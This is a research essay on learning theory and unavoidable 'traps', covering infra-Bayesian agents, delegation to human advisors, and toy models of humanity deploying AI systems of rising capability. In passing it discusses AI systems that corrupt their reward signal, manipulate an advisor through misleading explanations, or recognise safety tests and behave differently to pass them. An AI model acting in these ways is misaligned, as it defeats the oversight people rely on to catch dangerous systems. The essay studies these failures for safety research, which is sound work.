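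Gelb illustrates this with a bet. A predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each with even odds. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answers don't influence the truth, thinks the bet is favourable. But Omega can foresee his answers and asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he is right on both, which has a probability of 1/4, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid's law leaves open how Omega chooses. Her worst case is a loss if she bets and 0 if she refuses, so she refuses.

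A single law can cover many worlds that nobody could list separately. Suppose the earlier learner with a bad response to the square-free sequence loses 3 points for each 1 it observes and 1 point for each bad action (numbers made up for illustration). Under a simple law, every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and Murphy chooses the other bits. The square-free sequence satisfies this law. Against an agent without the flaw, Murphy does best by showing a 1 whenever the law allows, which is 2/3 of the time, so the agent loses 2 points per step. Against the flawed agent, Murphy can show the square-free sequence, which has a 1 only about 61% of the time but provokes the bad action at every step, so the agent loses 2.82 points per step. The flawed agent therefore has a regret of at least 0.82 points per step under this law. An agent that has learned the law can't have the flaw, even though no hypothesis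 describes the sequence exactly.

A law still has to describe the environment closely enough. With infra-bandits, where Murphy chooses each bit within limits that depend only on the agent's action, the alternating pattern can still trigger the bad action. If Murphy could choose every bit freely, the agent would lose 3 points per step when shown only 1s. A flawed agent loses only 2.5 per step when the bits alternate, so the flaw doesn't make the worst case any worse. Under tighter limits, the alternating pattern is unlikely to last. More generally, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that when things go better than any law led the agent to expect, the guarantee may no longer constrain what the agent does, and it might do something harmful, such as touching a hot stove.

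Using laws instead of ordinary environments does not remove traps either. An ordinary environment is a law that permits just one distribution, so the two-button worlds are also a pair of laws, and that pair is still unlearnable. The known learnable classes of laws are close relatives of the ordinary ones. They are infra-bandits and finite-state POMDP laws under which the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

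The class could instead contain a single law under which one button is good, without specifying which. If the agent presses A with probability p, its worst-case value is the smaller of p and 1 − p, so tossing a fair coin is optimal and has a regret of 0. As with merging X and Y into a world with a hidden coin, the regret falls but the agent still ends up in hell half the time.

### An experiment with costly arms

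*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first working agent of this kind and tests it on a "trap bandit". One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe world has no trap, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000.

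The Bayesian agents begin with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for the worse case, although it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better. These are the results for agents that always take the action they currently rate highest:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
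| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helps the misinformed Bayesian, whose median regret with it is still 595.2. But the infra-Bayesian agent's design leads to Bayesian paranoia in mostly safe worlds, where its regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret on average in those worlds, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

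The experiment tests less than its name suggests, because the agent can keep playing after losing 1,000, so its mistakes are large losses rather than traps. The misinformed Bayesian includes the true world among its hypotheses but gives it too little weight, so the comparison shows the effect of a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues list further limits: the problems have no changing state, the hypothesis spaces are small, and the regret bounds are still linear.

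In another of their tests, something unknown resets each arm's odds of paying out at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm kept paying better, because an adversary could be luring it. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed odds would choose the same arm.

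### Acting in an unlearnable class

If the class must be too broad to be learnable, the agent can still aim for Bayes-optimality, which in the two-button worlds means pressing the button more likely to be the right one. But the construction from logical formulas showed that, with traps, even approximating Bayes-optimality is NP-hard.

NP-hardness rules out a fast method that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case, but a fast method might still guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum. For many NP-hard problems, researchers have at least a conjecture about the best such fraction. Kosoy suggests looking for a similar result here, with some fixed policy as the baseline. She also asks whether the problem is harder than NP. If it is PSPACE-hard, for example, she thinks a neat result of this kind is much less likely.

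She is also reluctant to settle for good performance on average, because success in our universe might then be luck. One reply is that evolution selected a prior that works from among many simple ones. That would explain how animals came to have a good prior, but not why any simple prior works in our universe.

Her own proposals aim for what she calls opportunistic guarantees, which apply only when circumstances allow. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* applies this idea to the expanding safety envelope. With a rich class, the agent may never be certain that an action is safe, but its beliefs may at some point come close to a prior under which it could discover safe actions step by step. From then on, the guarantee would require it to perform accordingly.

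A second proposal also deals with the computational problem. It assumes that the agent can quickly compute its prior's predictions after any history but can't compute the best policy. The agent runs simulations to search for a simpler description that holds under its prior, such as a small machine that marks certain actions as safe, together with a law under which these actions cause no lasting loss. Mistakes in this search waste only computing time, since running most programs has no irreversible effects. When the agent finds a useful description, it uses an ordinary learning algorithm to act on it. As it makes real observations, it repeats the search with its updated beliefs. Kosoy has sketched this design but not proved a theorem about it.

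In the earlier example with two buttons and two levers, an opportunistic guarantee would require nothing before the first press, because nothing the agent could learn would make the choice of button safe. If the agent presses the good button, it reaches a room where trying a lever takes only one step, so it should find the good lever almost at once. If it presses the bad button, it ends up in hell, where it meets the guarantee because there is nothing left to learn. Unlike asymptotic optimality, an opportunistic guarantee doesn't force the agent to test every possible trap. But an agent can meet it even after pressing the button less likely to be good for no reason, so we still have to judge the first press by its average value under the prior.

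## World models that include AI catastrophe

The buttons, doors and cliffs represent dangers that Kosoy expects from AI. She counts several potentially irreversible AI failures as traps: a system attacks its user, modifies itself in a harmful way, or has its inputs or reward signal corrupted.

Whether corruption is a trap depends on how we measure value. Suppose an AI system takes control of its reward signal and sets it to 1 forever. If value means the total of that signal, this is the best action available. It is a trap only if value reflects what the user wanted the signal to measure. In her 2018 research agenda, Kosoy treats corruption as a special case of traps, assuming that the system should reach its goals without entering corrupt states. She warns that a system that ignores the possibility of corruption may have an incentive to cause it.

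The same framework covers the destruction of the AI system, which Kosoy models as a move to a state that the environment never leaves. The reward in that state is the expected value of the universe continuing without the system. Being switched off is therefore not a trap if the world does just as well afterwards. When it is a trap, the system cannot learn this from experience, because it could not act afterwards on what it had learned.

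The learner in these examples is the AI system, and people are part of its environment. We can also treat humanity as the learner, in which case deploying an AI system is one of its actions. Humanity then has nobody to ask which actions are safe, whereas an AI system can ask people.

### The AI system as the learner

Kosoy mainly proposes that an AI system delegate to a human advisor. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she says she starts with generous assumptions about people and then relaxes them. An early version assumed that the user's most likely action was the best one. Delegative reinforcement learning assumes only that the advisor is sane, and a later protocol assumes even less.

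Delegation could also cover self-modification. At first the system would only propose changes to itself, explaining in ordinary language why each is safe and useful, and the advisor would decide whether to accept them. To prevent manipulation, the system would give only explanations the advisor might have written.

In the comments on the 2018 agenda, Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, objected that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so in a situation the AI has created. Her example is an AI carrying out a plan for a nuclear reactor while the advisor does not understand how reactors work. Kosoy agreed that the problem was real and suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. Because the AI imitates a best-case version of the advisor, it would have to keep the diary too. An advisor would not build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so the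 AI would not either.

Taylor thought this amounted to requiring transparency. Kosoy agreed but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning method itself instead of a separate technique. The proposal assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world. A misleading entry that persuaded the advisor to do something irreversible would violate that assumption.

The AI's own hypotheses can also be dangerous. Kosoy discusses a scenario from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which a distant superintelligence called Mu simulates worlds that look exactly like Earth up to some crucial moment. The AI cannot tell whether it is on Earth or in Mu's simulation. If it thinks the simulation is more likely, it may do whatever Mu rewards at that moment, which would be disastrous if it is actually on Earth.

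A delegating AI would notice that its hypotheses disagree about which action is safe, and let the advisor act. If the advisor behaves as people on Earth do, the AI can discard the Mu hypothesis. Kosoy cautions that the attack might still work if the AI considers Mu overwhelmingly more likely than Earth. For example, an AI that drops every hypothesis with a probability below 0.01 would drop Earth if Mu's probability were 0.995, and would then have no reason to delegate.

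Taylor asked whether this approach gives up on long-term predictions, which nobody can test easily. Kosoy replied that it does so only partly. Where traps make testing impossible, the AI has to rely on what it learned from the advisor, and therefore on human judgment.

### How humanity has avoided traps

Relying on human judgment raises the question of how humans learned to avoid traps. Parents protect children while they explore, and evolution has built some knowledge of danger into human DNA. But Kosoy acknowledges that these explanations can't go back indefinitely, because no advisor taught humanity as a whole.

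In 2018 she hypothesised that humanity happens to live in a fairly favourable environment and, on some level, knows it. A single person or small group would find it hard to lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try the same unusual policy at once. History would then loosely resemble episodic learning, with each human life as an episode. A fatal mistake ends one episode, and others can learn from it.

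Kosoy suggested making this precise by limiting how far a new policy may depart from a familiar one. In a simple version, suppose the familiar policy falls into a trap with probability ε over some period, and the new policy makes no course of events more than C times as likely as the familiar policy does. The new policy's chance of falling into a trap is then at most Cε. If ε is one in a million and C is 1,000, that chance is at most one in a thousand. However, a system that searches for effective plans can easily bring about events that undirected behaviour would almost never produce, so C may be too large for the bound to be useful.

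Taylor objected that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning. Her examples were nuclear deterrence and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Dealing with CFCs took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover in one lifetime, so she did not think individual lives were the right unit of analysis. She was willing to assume that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, which helps reasoning generalize, but not that large-scale destruction is difficult.

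Part of this disagreement was about the word "learning", by which Kosoy meant only that the agent does not know the environment at the start. That definition allows any amount of reasoning. She also saw no problem with people inheriting the discoveries of earlier generations, since learning across episodes is supposed to work that way. No small group could easily have used CFCs to destroy humanity, and as far as she knew, governments acted on them only after some damage was apparent. Some other risks have to be handled correctly the first time.

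To support the idea that destruction is hard, Kosoy asked why billions of years of evolution had never produced a gene sequence that wiped out all life. Taylor replied that most species have gone extinct. She would not be satisfied with an outcome in which 99% of people died, even if the survivors could rebuild, and she thought foreseeable technology could cause losses on that scale. The evidence from evolution has the same weakness as the record of early physics experiments, because if life had ended, nobody would be here to ask.

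Neither side's argument in the exchange is very reassuring about AI. Kosoy wrote in the agenda that her hypothesis does not bode well for humanity's chances of surviving AI risk, although she later called the remark very speculative. If people have been safe mainly because small groups could do only limited damage, a technology that lets a small group affect everyone removes that protection. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly all humans. Its failure shows that such weapons were hard to obtain then, but it doesn't show that they will remain hard to obtain.

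### Exploring one layer at a time

Kosoy then proposed a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which reality has layers that increasingly powerful learners explore. Evolution comes before humanity as a whole, followed by individuals and small groups, and perhaps by advanced AI. Each learner inherits what the previous one discovered. The assumption is that learner $A_0$ has only a small chance $\varepsilon_0$ per unit of time of entering a trap. After $A_0$ has run for a time $T_0$, the next learner, $A_1$, knows enough to have only a small chance $\varepsilon_1$, and so on. The total risk is at most

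$$\varepsilon_0T_0+\varepsilon_1T_1+\varepsilon_2T_2+\cdots.$$

As a made-up example, suppose three learners run for a million, 10,000 and 100 years, with yearly risks of $10^{-8}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. Each contributes at most 1%, so the total risk is at most 3%. A more powerful learner can be riskier per year if it needs less time to learn what the next one has to know. If it runs for longer than it needs to, the total risk grows.

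Taylor did not think humanity could fully explore even its current layer, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that she meant the opposite, because people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea without trying it. She wanted to identify environments where learners consistently gain such knowledge before they reach the trap.

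The disagreement sharpened over an agent that is not quite sure which hypothesis is true. Under Thompson sampling, an agent acts on one hypothesis at a time, drawn at random according to its beliefs. Taylor pointed out that such an agent would start a nuclear war with probability 5% in each learning period if it gave a 5% chance to a world where nuclear war is beneficial. If its beliefs did not change, it would more likely than not start one within 14 periods.

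Kosoy's answer was that the agent should give less weight to worlds where it would perform badly anyway. She wrote this as an equation for an optimistic prior ξ, starting from an ordinary prior ξ₀:

$$\xi(\mu)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\xi_0(\mu)\,e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\pi_\xi)}.$$

Here $\pi_\xi$ is a slightly randomized version of the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ, β sets the degree of optimism, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prior and the policy depend on each other, so a solution is a mutually consistent pair. In Taylor's example, an agent that leans against war will usually avoid it. Its regret is then high in the world where war is beneficial, so the prior gives that world less weight.

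The problem with this is that the agent can become nearly certain of either world without evidence, as the two buttons show. Suppose ξ₀ gives the worlds even odds, β = 5, and we ignore the randomization. If the agent presses A, its regret is 0 in world X and 1 in world Y. World X then gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 0.993, which makes pressing A the best choice. By the same calculation, an agent that presses B can be 99.3% sure of world Y. Likewise, an agent that began with a 95% belief that war was beneficial could become more confident of it.

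Taylor called the equation a hack. She compared it to assuming that things magically end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. She then listed features of the actual world that make traps easier to avoid. Physical laws are local, and most effects of a local action dissipate, for example into heat. A city is similar enough to a nation that people can study the city before they act on the nation. Many copies of an agent can try different strategies, and the copies that succeed can take over the resources of those that fail. People nearby often share one's interests, as parents do when they make a child's surroundings safe.

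Kosoy found these principles reasonable. She took several of them to mean that the environment is effectively reversible for the human species, as long as nobody applies too much optimization power to it. Strict reversibility is impossible, but sunlight is a long-lasting source of the order needed to repair damage.

Several items in the list are less certain to hold for AI. Its actions can involve a lot of optimization power, and identical copies of one system may all make the same mistake at once, whereas Taylor's copies try different strategies. Taylor noted that small changes can have large and predictable effects inside computers. She added that somebody has usually built and maintained such a system, so at least some agents can understand important things about it. How far this holds for an AI system depends on how well its developers understand it.

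When Kosoy asked which assumption would exclude the two-button worlds, Taylor said neither world should be excluded. She preferred to give up asymptotic optimality and optimize a utility function under a well-chosen prior. She thought asymptotic optimality could suit bounded problems but not steering a civilization. Kosoy pointed out that the standard she uses is asymptotic in the discount factor, not in time, so a civilization's first fatal mistake counts in full. Taylor's objection still applies if the civilization's realistic hypotheses form an unlearnable class, because it then cannot use the standard to decide what to do.

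*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, includes the advice not to let an agent explore, and to have a person or another trusted party do it instead. That could work for an AI system, but when people themselves are the learner, someone still has to be the first to explore.

### A dangerous level of capability

A made-up class of worlds shows what the condition requires of humanity. At each step, humanity chooses which level of AI capability to deploy, from 0 to 10. Level j gives a reward of 0.5 + 0.05j per step, from 0.5 at level 0 (no advanced AI) to 1 at level 10. In world k, where k is between 1 and 10, deploying level k or above reduces the reward to 0 forever. In an eleventh world, every level is safe. Humanity knows all this but not which world it is in. The best policy in world k is to deploy level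 k − 1 from the start.

Without any warning signs, this class is unlearnable. Worlds 5 and 6 look the same until humanity deploys level 5 or above. Let τ be the step when it first does so, and let D be the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, which is 0 if it never does. In world 5, the regret is at least 0.7D, because the catastrophe destroys a reward of 0.7 per step. In world 6, it is at least 0.05(1 − D), because staying at level 4 or below forgoes at least 0.05 per step. Whatever D is, the regret in one of the two worlds is at least about 0.047. This holds however close γ is to 1, because waiting provides no information.

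The policy with the lowest worst-case regret can be far from the safest. Over all eleven worlds, the lowest worst-case regret is 0.334. Humanity achieves this by picking one level at random and staying there. It picks level 0 with probability 0.331 and each higher level m with probability 1/(10 + m). In world 1, this policy causes a catastrophe about two times out of three. Staying at level 0 forever never causes a catastrophe, but its worst-case regret is higher, at 0.5.

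### When a warning comes first

Now suppose that in world k, only level k − 1 produces incidents. At each step spent there, with probability 0.01, something visibly goes wrong but does no lasting harm and, for simplicity, doesn't affect the reward.

Humanity can start at level 0 and wait 1,000 steps at each level. If it sees an incident, it stays at that level permanently. Otherwise, it moves up one level. Its chance of missing the warning is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. This is an example of Kosoy's layers, because humanity can learn at each level whether the next one is safe.

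To learn the class, humanity has to wait longer as γ rises, so that the chance of missing the warning goes to 0. If it waits n steps per level, its regret in any of the worlds is at most

$$2.75\,n\,(1-\gamma)+0.99^n.$$

The 2.75 is the total reward per step that the policy gives up by working through the ten lower levels in the world where everything is safe. With n = 100 ln(1/(1−γ)), the second term is at most 1 − γ, so the bound goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, and the class is learnable.

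The time this takes may still be long. If a step is a day, waiting 1,000 days at each of ten levels takes about 27 years. In the world where every level is safe, the regret from waiting is as follows:

| γ | Horizon if a step is a day | Regret from waiting 1,000 days per level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 2.7 years | 0.47 |
| 0.9999 | 27 years | 0.20 |
| 0.99999 | 270 years | 0.027 |
| 0.999999 | 2,700 years | 0.003 |

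With a horizon of 27 years, waiting 300 days per level would cut the worst-case regret from 0.20 to about 0.10, but the warning would be missed about one time in twenty. At a fixed γ, a policy with low regret may therefore run a considerable risk of catastrophe to reach the benefits sooner.

The warning also has to come at a level that humanity doesn't skip. If each new generation of AI systems is two levels above the last, humanity goes from level 4 to level 6. In world 6 the incidents happen only at level 5, so humanity never sees them. Either the steps in capability have to be small or the warnings have to begin further below the fatal level.

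Humanity has to wait longer if there are false alarms. Suppose incidents also happen at other safe levels, with probability 0.002 per step. A single incident is then weak evidence, and humanity has to estimate how often incidents occur. It needs about 5,000 steps at a given level to keep its chance of mistaking one rate for the other there near 0.00004.

Humanity may also not know how common the warnings are. We can model this with a class that contains a version of each world for every incident rate 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This larger class is still learnable by the theorem on countable classes, since any finite part of it has a lowest rate. But it is not uniformly learnable. At any γ, some rates are so low that a warning is unlikely to arrive within the horizon, so the worst-case regret over the class is at least 0.334, as it was without warnings.

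### Worlds that give no warning

Adding a single silent world to the class with reliable warnings makes it unlearnable. Suppose that in this world levels 1 and above are all fatal, and level 0 produces no incidents. Until humanity leaves level 0, it cannot distinguish this world from the one where every level is safe. For any policy, the regrets in these two worlds add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25. This holds even if humanity has watched level 0 for a million steps without an incident.

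Adding the silent world makes the class unlearnable however unlikely that world is, as with the alarm in the room with two doors. Excluding it makes the class learnable again, but the exclusion needs a justification. Uneventful earlier levels cannot provide one, because those levels would be uneventful in the silent world too. The justification has to come from something else, such as an understanding of how the systems work or a reason to think that dangerous systems would fail in smaller ways first.

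AI companies disclosed incidents involving their own systems in 2026, so failures can become visible without ending in a global catastrophe. To be warnings in this example, incidents must also be more common, or different in kind, when the fatal level is near. If they happened equally often at every level in every world, they would show that AI systems can fail but give no information about k. People also have to find out about them. If companies noticed and reported only one incident in ten, the visible rate would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 per step, and the wait would be ten times as long.

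Developers can also test a system for warnings before they deploy it. But some recent models can recognise when they are being tested, and a dangerous model that behaves differently in tests may pass them. How much this matters depends on whether recognition makes warnings rarer or removes them. Suppose a model shows dangerous behaviour in 1% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises each test independently with probability 0.9, about 10,000 tests reduce the chance of missing the danger to below 0.00005. If it recognises every test, the developers are in a silent world, and more tests of the same kind will not help.

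A safe model and a dangerous model that recognises every test can be hard to tell apart by their results, because both pass. If a model visibly recognises some tests, developers at least know that the problem exists. They can try to build tests that it cannot recognise, or examine it in ways that do not depend on its behaviour.

### When waiting is also a trap

The waiting policy works because level 0 is safe in every world. Level 0 would no longer always be safe if we added a "rescue world". In that world, all levels of AI are harmless, but some other disaster, such as a pandemic, will reduce the reward to 0 forever after step L unless humanity has deployed level 5 or above by then.

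Compare it with world 5, where level 5 is fatal and level 4 produces incidents with probability 0.01 per step. An incident at level 4 shows that humanity is in world 5 and should go no further. If no incident happens by step L, it has to choose between two risks. Let d be the probability that it deploys level 5 or above by step L in the rescue world. As γ goes to 1, its regret there is at least 1 − d. In world 5, a missed warning has a probability of $0.99^L$ and leads to a regret of at least $0.7\,d\,(0.99)^L$ on average. The best choice of d makes the two equal:

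| Deadline L, in steps | Chance of no incident by then | Lowest possible worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 |

The pair is unlearnable for every fixed deadline, as with a limited number of inspections. In practice, a deadline of 1,000 steps causes hardly any difficulty, but one of 100 steps forces a serious gamble. The difficulty depends on whether the evidence about AI arrives before the other disaster.

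Evidence about the other disaster can also resolve the conflict. If the pandemic is visible long before step L in the rescue world and never appears in world 5, humanity can stay at a low level until it sees a pandemic. Both worlds then allow the same cautious policy at the start, just as the garden and the pit did once there was a truthful label.

### Worlds where every policy fails

Suppose instead that the pandemic comes in a world where level 5 is also fatal. Humanity loses everything at step L if it stays below level 5, and no later than step L if it reaches level 5. No policy can earn a reward after step L, so every policy's regret is at most L(1−γ), which goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. Adding this world to a learnable class therefore leaves the class learnable.

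A policy can therefore provably learn a class of AI scenarios even if catastrophe is certain in some of them. If even the best policy has only a 30% chance of survival, low regret means only that the learned policy does nearly as well. As with the merged buttons, to know whether humanity survives, we need to know the best attainable value in each world as well as the regret.

Whether deploying is a trap also depends on whose regret we count. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to deploy level 10 in a world where every level above 0 is fatal, and each is certain that the other will deploy at the first step regardless of what the first does. Holding back then gains neither company anything, because the catastrophe happens anyway, so deploying is not a trap for either company and each one's regret is 0. If the two acted as one agent, they could both hold back and earn 0.5 at every step,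 so their joint regret for deploying is 0.5.
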